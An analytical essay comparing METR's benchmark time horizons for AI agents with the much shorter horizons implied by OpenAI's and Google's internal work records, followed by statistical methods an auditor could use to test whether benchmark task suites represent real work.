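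At Google DeepMind, AI writes 75% of the lines of code but completes only 12% of finished pieces of work without human edits. The figures can differ this much because an agent can write most of the code in every pull request and still finish few of them alone. The 12% isn't a success rate, because it excludes any work an engineer edited, whether they renamed one variable or rewrote all of it.

Google also released a chart of success by task length, which Naam describes as very similar to OpenAI's. It covers only one period, so it doesn't show how fast agents are improving. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the 217-page safety report, the blogger thezvi complains that the report often gives scores without enough information to interpret them.

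Anthropic, the third large American developer, has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, Naam says, and METR had to redact the most compelling evidence from its study of acceleration there.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the companies' figures into time horizons and compares them with estimates derived from METR's chart. He puts the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed four times out of five, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

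Several steps here are Naam's own. OpenAI's records gave a horizon shorter than 16 minutes, which Naam raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He describes adjusting only the OpenAI figure, so the two companies' horizons may not be comparable.

The 9-hour and 6-hour horizons are estimates, not METR measurements. The longest 80% horizon that Naam reports from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For later models, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score published by Epoch AI, and a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the index. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, which implies that the horizon doubles roughly every 4.3 months. The rule is based on models that METR has tested, and nobody knows whether it holds for stronger ones.

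If we use METR's measurement of 4 hours instead, the gap is 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. These figures probably understate the gap, because both companies had newer models by October.

Naam also says that the *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, overestimated the length of real-world tasks by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that the AI Futures Project used METR's definition of length and had warned that real-world times might be very different. The gap therefore doesn't by itself refute the forecast, but it is a good reason not to read the forecast as one about ordinary research tasks.

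### How much of the gap is real?

#### Whose hours?

METR mostly timed people who were new to the code. In its small experiment with its own repository, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Naam mentions an estimate that this slowdown is up to tenfold, but argues that the gaps he reports are too large for it to explain.

It could still explain most of the gaps. If a task that takes METR's contractors ten hours would take an OpenAI researcher one hour, OpenAI's gap shrinks from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. The same adjustment shrinks Google's gap from 41-fold to 4.1-fold. OpenAI's gap would be less than twofold at the top of METR's range and more than sixfold at the bottom.

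This assumes that OpenAI's estimates are for someone who knows the code, but OpenAI defines the length only as the time a human would take. If the estimates are for a competent newcomer, they already measure the same kind of time as METR's, and expertise explains none of the gap. OpenAI could find out by timing employees and outsiders on the same few dozen tasks.

Even if expertise explains the gap, that only partly helps METR. tuesdaybornwhale's *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* uses the same experiment to criticise the benchmark. Most software development relies on knowledge of the project, so the useful comparison is between AI and people who have that knowledge. METR has so far responded by choosing tasks that need little context, which makes the timings fairer but doesn't make the tasks more like real software work. A company deciding whether an agent can replace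 its own engineers should use the shorter horizon.

#### Unclear requests

Some requests in company records fail because nobody could have fulfilled them as written. METR's suite should contain few such requests, because its tasks are meant to be self-contained and fair to both people and models. Impossible requests lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% horizon.

Suppose that a share $c$ of requests is bound to fail whatever its length, and that the agent's true 50% horizon on the rest is $h$. With $\beta = 1$, the logged success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

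$$\frac{1-c}{1+t/h}$$

Without hopeless requests, the 80% horizon is a quarter of $h$. If 10% of requests are hopeless, the 80% horizon halves, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only a fifth. At 15%, the 80% horizon is a quarter of what it would be with no hopeless requests. At 20%, it drops to zero, because even the shortest tasks fail one time in five.

Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment for such requests doesn't change his overall conclusions much, but it does affect the size of the gap he finds. If he missed another one in ten requests, the horizon at OpenAI could be about half an hour and the gap about 16-fold.

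Whether these failures should count is debatable. They should count if the aim is to measure how often delegated work comes back finished, because unclear requests are part of the job. Comparing agents with people requires knowing how often a human colleague would succeed with the same request, and neither company has published such a baseline. It might be well below 100%. In METR's SWE-bench study, maintainers approved only 68% of human patches that were known to be good, so by that standard even skilled programmers would miss the 80% success rate that an 80% horizon requires.

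Many users also don't need an 80% success rate. If a researcher can check a result in five minutes, it may be worth giving an agent a three-hour task that it completes only 46% of the time. In an OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Their answers suggest that agents are useful for tasks longer than 16 minutes, although the researchers work for the company that makes the model and the choice was hypothetical.

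### Is the gap growing?

Expertise and unclear requests mostly affect the size of the gap at a given time. They would make it grow only if the share of unclear requests or the advantage of experts changed over time. Naam claims that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would predict.

OpenAI's success rates seem to contradict this, since they doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour tasks in seven months. We can compare the two claims roughly by fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's published rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups:

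| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both claims can be true because the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as benchmark horizons do, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. On this fit, agents could do many more long tasks than before but were still unreliable on short ones, so the success curve got flatter ($\beta$ fell from about 1 to 0.66).

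The 80% row is much less reliable than the 50% row because it extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data. Its closeness to Naam's adjusted 16 minutes is therefore partly luck. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and the doubling time about 6 months, which would have removed most of the slowdown. A shift in delegation could easily cause a change of that size.

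Naam's window from June to October is also short. A horizon that doubles every four months would double in that period. If the horizon for real work doubled every eight months, it would grow by 41%. OpenAI's method is probably too imprecise to tell these apart. Over a year, the difference would be much clearer, with eightfold growth at the four-month rate and less than threefold at the eight-month rate, if OpenAI kept its method and corrected for changes in the mix of work.

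Naam has good evidence that benchmark horizons are much longer than the tasks agents reliably complete at OpenAI and Google. His evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because it comes from one company, covers four months and concerns the success level that unclear requests most easily distort.

### What the gap means for forecasts

If the gap stays constant, it only delays the date at which agents reach a given horizon on real work. For a gap of factor $g$ and a doubling time $D$, the delay is

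$$D \log_2 g$$

OpenAI's 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, agents would reach a given horizon on real work about 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark. Google's 41-fold gap gives about 21 months. If expertise accounts for a factor of ten in OpenAI's gap, the remaining delay is about 7 months. But 20 months is the right figure for estimating when agents will match people who know the project.

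A growing gap has much larger consequences. Consider a task that takes a person a month, or about 170 working hours, and Naam's two starting points, 9 hours on the benchmark and 16 minutes on real work:

| | Time until the 80% horizon reaches a month |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, doubling every 4 months | 17 months |
| Real work, doubling every 4 months | 37 months |
| Real work, doubling every 8 months | 75 months |

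With a constant gap, the delay is 20 months whether the task takes a day or a month. If real work instead has a doubling time of eight months, the delay is nearly five years for month-long tasks and longer for year-long ones. Forecasters would then need a separate trend for real work, because no fixed correction to METR's dates would be enough.

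## How can a task suite be compared with the work it stands for?

Company records suggest that agents do much worse on real research work than on METR's suite, but they can't show how much of the gap comes from METR's choice of tasks. Measuring that requires comparing the suite with tasks drawn from the work it stands for, which an outside auditor could do in five steps. The early steps take little work, while the last takes much more but is far more conclusive.

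The methods come from older fields. Survey statisticians draw samples and correct unrepresentative ones. Psychologists who build tests check each test's content validity, which Bean and colleagues define as whether the tasks represent all important aspects of what the test measures. Econometricians, following Charles Manski, calculate how wrong an estimate could be when part of the data is missing.

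### Step 1: Get the population, the frame and a drop log

The auditor first asks the developer what work the score should describe and what list the tasks came from. "Software engineering" is too vague an answer, but "issues that maintainers closed in 2025 in these 500 repositories" is precise enough for two auditors to agree on whether a task belongs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers running trials of AI tools should state which people, tasks, organisations and AI systems their findings cover.

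When researchers state the frame they drew tasks from, readers can also see what was filtered out. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, started from the 18,796 task statements in O\*NET. They kept 2,131 computer tasks from 287 occupations, sorted them by the skills they need, and focused on skills "feasible for automation". They then assembled 16 test tasks, which they estimate to represent 71.9% of the daily activities in those occupations. Because they described the automation filter, a critic can object that it may remove work that machines find hard. The filter does less harm here than it would in a benchmark, because the study mainly compares how people and agents go about a task.

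The developer should also publish a log of every task it considered, including the ones it dropped. For each task, the auditor needs:

- the dates on which the developer considered it and made a decision;
- the reason for the decision;
- whether anyone had run a model on it by then, and how the model did.

Some developers already publish parts of such a log. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports adding 73 tasks to the original 170, removing 15, and changing the definition or human time of 53 others. The published records for SWE-bench Verified come closer to a full log. According to Epoch AI, three annotators judged each candidate task on the clarity of the issue, the quality of the tests and whether it was solvable, which removed over two thirds of the candidates. With *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI released the annotations for all of SWE-bench's test tasks, not just the 500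 it kept. An auditor can therefore undo part of the selection, for example by restoring the vaguely worded tasks while still leaving out those whose tests reject correct solutions.

A log should use a fixed list of reasons for excluding tasks, because some exclusions raise the score and others lower it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, sorts faulty tasks into four groups. In the first three, tests require details the prompt never mentions, prompts omit requirements, or prompts mislead. Dropping these tasks tends to raise scores. In the fourth, tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, so dropping these tasks lowers scores. Which tasks are judged faulty can also depend on the review method. Human annotators flagged 249 tasks, or 34.1% of the set, while an automated pipeline flagged 200.

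A drop log can't reveal tasks that nobody thought of, so if a developer's staff only imagine programming tasks, the log will show no sign of bias. Staff could also leave entries out of the log. To guard against that, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the candidate list (a short code that changes if anyone edits the list) before running any models. Anyone later given the list could then check that no tasks had been removed since, and the tasks could stay private in the meantime.

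### Step 2: Have blind raters compare the tasks

The auditor now draws a random sample of real tasks from the frame, mixes them with the suite's tasks, and asks people who know the field to rate all of them on four features:

- how easily a program could check the result;
- how clear the request is;
- how much someone would need to know about the project or organisation;
- how much a mistake would cost.

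The raters must not have seen the models' results. If they know that every model failed a task, they may assume its instructions were unclear.

The auditor then compares the two sets of ratings. A small sample can reveal a large difference. If raters call 80% of the suite's tasks clear but only 40% of the real ones, 50 tasks of each kind are enough to rule out chance. Getting the material is harder, because real tasks have to come with the files and messages that the worker had, and developers such as METR would have to show the auditor tasks that they keep private.

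METR's messiness ratings, described earlier, are the closest thing to this among AI evaluations. But METR's raters scored only tasks in the suite, so their ratings can be used to compare those tasks with each other but not with real work.

Raters also need careful definitions. Hua and colleagues had a second author describe three benchmark tasks using their four-part scheme, without seeing the first author's version. The two agreed fully on 7 of the 12 entries and partly on the other 5. After they clarified the definitions, a third author agreed fully with the final version on 10 of the 12. These specialists had designed the scheme, so an auditor should expect less agreement from hired raters and test the form on a few tasks first.

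It is also hard to hide a task's origin from raters, because benchmark instructions tend to be tidier than a colleague's message. The auditor could rewrite everything in one style, but that usually makes vague requests clearer, which would hide one of the differences under study. It is probably better to leave the wording alone and ask raters to guess where each task came from. If they are nearly always right, the auditor knows that the ratings weren't blind.

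A difference in features doesn't prove that the score is biased. If models handle vague requests as well as clear ones, a suite of clear requests still gives an accurate score. Whether a difference matters also depends on what people use the score for. Hua and colleagues cite the psychologist Messick, who held that validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score, rather than a property of the test itself. So a suite of clear requests may be good evidence about freelance programming jobs that come with a written specification.

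### Step 3: Test whether inclusion predicts success

To find out whether the differences matter, the auditor compares models' results on suite tasks with their results on similar tasks outside the suite. Longer tasks are harder, so the comparison has to hold human time constant. One way is to add a term to METR's success curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t) + \gamma z$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon on tasks outside the suite, and $z$ is 1 for suite tasks and 0 for others. If $\gamma$ is zero, suite tasks are no easier for models than other tasks of the same length. If $\gamma$ is positive, the horizon is $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times as long on suite tasks as on others. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of two-hour tasks in the suite and 45% of two-hour tasks outside it. With $\beta = 1$, its horizon is about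 1.8 times as long on suite tasks.

The auditor can also fit the curve to several generations of models to check whether the bias is steady or growing. The bias is steady if neither $\gamma$ nor $\beta$ changes.

The easiest comparison tasks to get are those that the developer built but didn't use. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that HCAST, METR's main collection, has 189 tasks in 78 families. METR's original study used 97 tasks from 46 families, so an auditor in 2025 could have asked METR to run its models on the other 92. METR has since added 73 more HCAST tasks to its suite, so it should now have many of the results that this comparison needs.

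Even then, with 97 tasks in one group and 92 in the other, the test would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 20 percentage points. The gap would have to be larger if results within task families are correlated. The test could easily miss a gap of 10 points, which would make the horizon about one and a half times too long if $\beta = 1$.

The comparison also can't detect a filter that both groups have passed through. A program scores every HCAST task, so comparing the used tasks with the unused ones can't show the effect of automatic scoring. Developers often drop a task before paying anyone to attempt it, so the dropped tasks may have no human completion times. The auditor would then have to use estimates from experts who haven't seen the models' results.

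### Step 4: Reweight the results and put bounds on what is missing

A pollster whose sample contains too many pensioners gives each of them less weight. An auditor can do the same with kinds of task, using the random sample from the blind rating to estimate how common each kind is in the population. Suppose they find this:

| Kind of work | Tasks in the suite | Model's success rate | Share of real work |
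|---|---|---|---|
| Well specified | 80 | 70% | 40% |
| Loosely specified | 20 | 30% | 35% |
| A kind with no tasks in the suite | 0 | Unknown | 25% |

The model's raw score is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. In real work, the two kinds of task that the suite covers contribute 0.4 × 70% + 0.35 × 30% = 38.5 percentage points. The remaining quarter of the work adds between 0 and 25 points, depending on how often the model succeeds at it, so the true success rate lies between 38.5% and 63.5%.

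The raw score of 62% is barely inside this range. It would be correct only if the model succeeded on 94% of the untested kind of work, yet the model succeeds on only 70% of well-specified tasks. Even on the work the suite covers, the raw score is too high, because the reweighted success rate there is 38.5 / 75, or about 51%.

#### Adding the sampling error

The range so far treats 70% and 30% as exact. But the 30% comes from six successes in 20 tasks and has a standard error of about 10 points. Because tasks of this kind make up 35% of the work, this adds a standard error of about 3.6 points to the overall figure, or a 95% margin of 7 points. That widens the range to between 31.5% and 70.5%. Including the smaller error from the 80 well-specified tasks widens it further, to between about 30% and 72%.

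This assumes that the 20 results are independent. If the tasks came from five families whose members always succeed or fail together, the 20 tasks would count as only five, and the 7-point margin would double to 14.

Adding 60 loosely specified tasks would cut that group's margin from 7 points to 3.5 but leave the 25-point range due to the missing kind of task. Adding even a few tasks of the missing kind would help more. If the auditor drew ten of them at random and the model solved two, the overall estimate would be 43.5%, give or take about 10 points.

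#### Where the method comes from

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces worst-case bounds to Cochran, who used them for surveys with missing data in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very conservative. Manski later applied them to causal inference and many other econometric problems. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) addresses a problem much like the auditor's. It estimates how reviews would turn out under a different way of assigning papers to reviewers, when some paper-reviewer pairs have no usable data. The researchers fill in the lowest possible outcome for all these pairs, then the highest, and widen the resulting range at both ends to allow for sampling error.

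AI evaluators occasionally reason this way too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* discusses some tasks that Epoch leaves out of its runs, and considers the extreme case of a model that solves every other task but none of these.

An auditor can narrow the range by making an assumption. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), for example, limits how far unobserved cases may differ on average from observed ones. Suppose the success rate on the missing kind of work is within 20 points of the 30% rate on loosely specified tasks, so between 10% and 50%. Then the true overall rate is between 41% and 51%, before sampling error, and the raw 62% is clearly too high. But nothing in the suite can confirm the 20-point limit, so the auditor should report the wider range as well.

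Bounds on a trend are even wider. If the next model succeeds on 90% of the well-specified tasks and 60% of the loosely specified ones, the raw score rises by 22 points, from 62% to 84%, and the range for real work moves to between 57% and 82%. The true rate could have risen by as much as 43.5 points or fallen by as much as 6.5. If the new model is at least as good as the old one at the missing kind of work, the true rate has risen by at least 18.5 points.

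#### Reweighting in AI evaluations

Two AI evaluations have reweighted their results, though neither used shares of real work. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 language models on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, in three ways: equally by subject, by number of questions, and with double weight for 23 quantitative and scientific subjects. The weighting changed the models' scores but not their ranking. If this holds more widely, a biased suite may still rank models correctly even when their scores are misleading. It may not hold for more varied work, because MMLU's subjects differ much less from each other than programming differs from, say, negotiating a contract.

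*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark prompts in different writing styles. The rewriting could fail more often for harder prompts, and losing those would leave a set that was too easy. The researchers therefore sorted prompts by difficulty, measured as the average score of all their models, and weighted the results to match the original mixture. An auditor can't do this with real work, because nobody knows the models' average score on tasks they haven't attempted.

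Reweighting can't correct for selection within a kind of task. If the developer's 20 loosely specified tasks are easier than most such tasks in real work, the 30% is too high, and the true rate could be below even the 38.5% "worst case".

### Step 5: Draw new tasks at random

The earlier steps compare only the features the auditor chose to rate, so they can miss something else that models struggle with. Drawing new tasks at random from the frame avoids this problem. Any link between which tasks are included and how well models do on them is then due to chance, and standard formulas give its likely size. The auditor runs the same models, with the same settings, on the new and old tasks. If the models do much worse on new tasks of the same length, the suite overstates their ability on the work in the frame, whatever the reason.

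Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) use a simulation in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* to illustrate why a larger convenience sample is no substitute for a random one. They drew samples from conversations in which people had rated every chatbot response, making responses that the user had rejected about twice as likely to be included as others. They then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. In samples of 5% of the responses, the correlation between inclusion and rating had a magnitude of only 0.029. But the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Nobody could have detected the bias from the sampled ratings alone.

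The tasks don't all need the same chance of selection, as long as the auditor knows each one's chance. An auditor who wants more of a rare kind can oversample it and correct for this with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool in survey statistics:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

$N$ is the number of tasks in the frame, $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is 1 if the model succeeds on task $i$ and 0 if it fails, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that task $i$ is selected. A sampled task that had a 1-in-50 chance of selection stands for 50 tasks in the frame.

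Kawano and colleagues also describe a way to reduce the amount of human grading. An AI judge grades every solution, people grade a random subset, and the average difference between the two corrects the judge's overall score. For example, if the judge passes 60% of 400 solutions, but its pass rate on a random 80 of them is 18 percentage points higher than the human graders', the corrected estimate is 42%. This works even with a biased judge, because the human grades measure its average error. A judge that often agrees with people makes the estimate more precise, but a poor judge does little to reduce the human grading needed.

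#### Why developers rarely do it

Few kinds of work come with a list of tasks to sample from. Open-source projects publish their issues, but most companies keep their assignments confidential, and many jobs leave no written record of separate tasks.

The auditor also won't be able to run every task they draw. Some will need a colleague's help, a live customer or six months to complete. These tasks have to stay in the count, because replacing them with more convenient ones would bring back the filters that the random draw was supposed to remove. Suppose the auditor draws 200 tasks, can run 150, and finds that a model succeeds on 45% of those. The success rate for all 200 then lies between 34%, if the model would fail every task that wasn't run, and 59%, if it would succeed on all of them.

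The labour required is another obstacle, though grading may not be the largest part of it. When METR tested models on small issues from its own repository, maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to score a solution, according to Kwa and colleagues. At that rate, they could score four attempts by each of five models at 200 tasks in about 230 hours, though longer projects would take more time to review. Timing people takes more work. METR's timed human attempts on its longer tasks lasted about 4.5 hours on average, so three attempts at each of 200 such tasks would take about 2,700 hours. Somebody also has to build a working environment for each task.

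A random sample is less efficient for comparing models because it will contain tasks that all of them pass or all of them fail. A developer has little to gain from discovering that its suite is unrepresentative, which is a good reason for a funder or a government institute to pay for the audit.

#### The nearest examples

METR's test on five issues from its own repository is one example, but it was far too small. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with more than 6,000 tasks derived from O\*NET and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take people about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded on more than 70%.

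This study uses a frame that the government made for other purposes and has humans judge the results, both of which an auditor would want. But it covers only text-based tasks that a language model could address, so it can't show how models do on the rest of each job. O\*NET also describes work in general statements that somebody has to turn into specific assignments, and those assignments may be clearer than the ones a worker would receive.

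It is hard to say whether the results agree with METR's trend, because the implied doubling time depends on $\beta$, the steepness of the success curve. With $\beta = 1$, a rise in success from 60% to 70% in 15 months implies that the horizon doubles about every two years, far more slowly than METR found. With a flatter curve, where $\beta$ is a third, the same rise implies a doubling time of about eight months.

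Random sampling is easier when the work has already been done. Kawano and colleagues mention that Pinterest uses a daily random sample to estimate how much content breaks its rules. An AI company could likewise draw a random sample of its agents' past assignments and have people grade them. The company would not need to build test environments, but the sample would represent only the work that users chose to delegate.

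### What would show intent?

None of these measurements shows why a suite is biased. To show that a developer chose tasks for their results, an auditor would have to check the drop log for decisions made after someone had seen models' results, and for drops that correlate with models' success more strongly than the stated reasons can explain.

The timing of a decision to remove a task proves little by itself, because developers often discover that a task is broken by looking at how models failed it. METR removed the 15 tasks after about a year of running models on the suite, which could easily have been routine maintenance. If a model passed 60% of the original 170 tasks and failed all 15 that were removed, the removal would raise its score to 66%.

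Nobody can pass an impossible task, so even an honest clean-up will remove more failures than successes. A correlation between dropped tasks and failures therefore doesn't prove cherry-picking. The auditor needs to know whether the developer applied the same standard to the tasks that models passed. To find out, the auditor could mix dropped tasks that models failed with kept tasks that models passed, and ask reviewers who don't know which is which to look for the faults named in the log. Finding unclear instructions in 60% of the dropped tasks and 10% of the kept ones would make the stated reason believable. If the rate is 60% in both groups, the developer enforced the rule only where it raised the score.

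Even this could happen without dishonesty. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the dataset caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. An audit of failures will mostly find faults that lower scores, because tests that are too lenient show up among the passes. OpenAI used its findings to argue for abandoning the benchmark. A developer who instead repaired only those tasks would inflate the score, even though each repair was justified. To avoid this, developers should also inspect a random sample of passed tasks.

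If a developer instead chose tasks for convenience, the log should contain rules fixed before anyone ran a model, such as METR's rule of dropping its shortest tasks if more than one person had failed them. It should also show that the developer dropped tasks because they were expensive to run or hard to score. Among tasks that were equally expensive to run and equally hard to score, the developer should be as likely to drop those that models passed as those that they failed.

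This test could miss cherry-picking by someone who knows what models are good at, because they can pick favourable tasks without running a model on any of them. Their log would then look the same as one kept by a developer with a small budget, and only direct evidence, such as internal messages or staff testimony, could establish intent.

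## Does the result survive a change of tasks or of statistical method?

A full audit needs new tasks and the developer's cooperation. But if a developer publishes how each model did on each task, as METR does, anyone can test how much a result depends on the choice of tasks or the method of fitting the curve. Several people have done this with METR's time horizons.

### Tests that need only the published results

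The simplest test is to leave out one task family, recalculate the doubling time, and repeat this for each family. METR's suite has 79 families, so this gives 79 estimates. If all of them are between six and eight months, no single family is responsible for the trend. If the estimate changes sharply when one family is left out, a critic knows which tasks to look at. Leaving out single tasks would be less informative, because the remaining tasks in a family tend to give much the same results as the missing one.

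Another test is to resample the task families. A program draws 79 times from the 79 families, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appear more than once and about 29 don't appear at all. It then refits the curves and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the result depends on which families METR happened to include.

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a procedure of this kind, which it runs separately for each model, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). This works for a single model's horizon but not for a trend across models, because a draw with many easy tasks raises every model's estimated horizon at once. An auditor should score all the models on the same draw and calculate one doubling time from it, so that much of the shared error cancels out.

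An auditor can also list many smaller suites that somebody might reasonably have published and report how often a claim holds across them. One sub-suite could contain only programming tasks, another only tasks with measured human times, and others random halves of the task families. A claim that holds in 98% of the sub-suites hardly depends on the choice of tasks, unlike one that holds in only 55%.

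This method comes from research on forecasting. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque et al., 2024) compared forecasting methods on a large collection of datasets. If a researcher reported only four well-chosen datasets, the number that most studies use, 46% of the methods could be made to look like the best, and 77% could be placed in the top three. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) had already shown that in machine learning, the choice of benchmark tasks alone can considerably change the ranking of methods.

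An auditor who has results for the tasks that the developer left out can also use sub-suites to look for evidence of cherry-picking. METR's original study used 97 of the 189 tasks in HCAST. With results for all 189, an auditor could draw 10,000 random sets of 97 and calculate a doubling time for each. If METR's own set showed faster progress than 9,900 of them, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

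These tests cannot show whether the result holds for kinds of work that the suite leaves out. A narrow suite may even do better on these tests than a varied one, because its tasks resemble each other and removing some of them changes the result less. Stability under resampling is therefore evidence only that the result holds for tasks like METR's.

### From 170 tasks to 228

METR changed its own suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, that had not been in the original study but had since passed its quality checks. It removed or altered other tasks, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring programs had errors, or models could easily get a good score without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

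The horizons moved by quite different amounts:

| Model | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
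| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Comparisons between models changed too. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's on the old suite, but only about one and a half times as long on the new one.

Because the older models moved down and the newer ones up, measured progress since 2023 got faster. The doubling time for that period fell from 165 days to 131. For the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because METR had not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused their old horizons. (It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in all.)

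METR points out that the new horizons generally fall within the old confidence intervals, as does the new doubling time since 2023. It cautions against taking too much reassurance from this, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite. With so much overlap, the two results should be closer together than the intervals suggest. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

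METR also moved to different software for running the tests. On the old tasks, this changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. On the new suite, each of the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizon with either program. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

The update is some evidence that METR didn't choose its original HCAST tasks to make progress look fast. If it had, adding tasks it had left out should have made progress look slower, but the measured rate of progress since 2023 rose by about a quarter. This isn't a clean test, because METR also removed and rewrote tasks, and the additions had to pass METR's own checks.

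### The fourteen tasks that mattered in 2025

During 2025, the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42, a writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original suite fell in that range. shash42 argued that this was far too few to support the conclusions people were drawing about AI timelines, investment or the US-China race.

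A few tasks can strongly affect a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the original suite was 59 minutes in the figures shash42 used, although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. Its horizon was this short because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which came mostly from cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic, which makes the model, held back from training it on such tasks because the skills are dangerous. If so, that decision lowered the model's horizon for software work in general.

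The HCAST paper publicly describes its tasks, and many of those in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which AI companies have their own reasons to train on. A company could raise its models' horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. If a model solves 7 of 14 tasks of about the same length, one more success raises its rate from 50% to 57%. If those tasks alone determined the horizon, that extra success would make it a third longer with $\beta = 1$.

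METR's curve uses a model's results on tasks of every length, so tasks close to the horizon don't determine the estimate alone. This makes the horizon less sensitive to any one task but more dependent on the curve having the right shape. A commenter on the post described redoing the analysis with local averages, which use only tasks close to the horizon in length. The confidence intervals were somewhat wider, but the overall trend was similar.

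shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically, because the trend appeared even when the horizons were calculated from each model's overall accuracy. A METR employee, speaking for themselves, tried a different curve and still found exponential growth. They attributed it to two facts about the data: the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length, and models' overall scores have risen roughly linearly.

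The suite's tasks range from about one second to more than 20 hours, or about 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each would contain about 6% of them, so a model would need roughly six more percentage points of accuracy to double its horizon. Another commenter gives overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. On the original suite, the five-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 came with a doubling of the horizon, which is close to the estimated six points per doubling.

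The exponential growth therefore depends on the human times, but it isn't an artifact of the logistic curve. On the same results, accuracy rose nine points between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the time horizon tripled. The horizon is more informative than accuracy only if the tasks that the newer model solved really do take people that much longer.

One reply to shash42 was that the trend rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other datasets, not just on the tasks in that range. Witkin doesn't accept the other datasets as independent support. In a reply quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI, he argues that they share METR's problems: many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are about as unrealistic, and the leading AI companies train heavily for all of them. He is right that repeating a study doesn't remove an error that every version shares.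 But the other datasets help answer shash42's objection, because small, separate sets of tasks are unlikely to all show exponential growth by chance.

### Does the choice of curve matter?

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its program had penalised steep curves, a common way to prevent extreme estimates when data are scarce. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat, which tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

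METR then tried about a dozen other ways to fit the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The results generally stayed inside the published confidence intervals, which were very wide.

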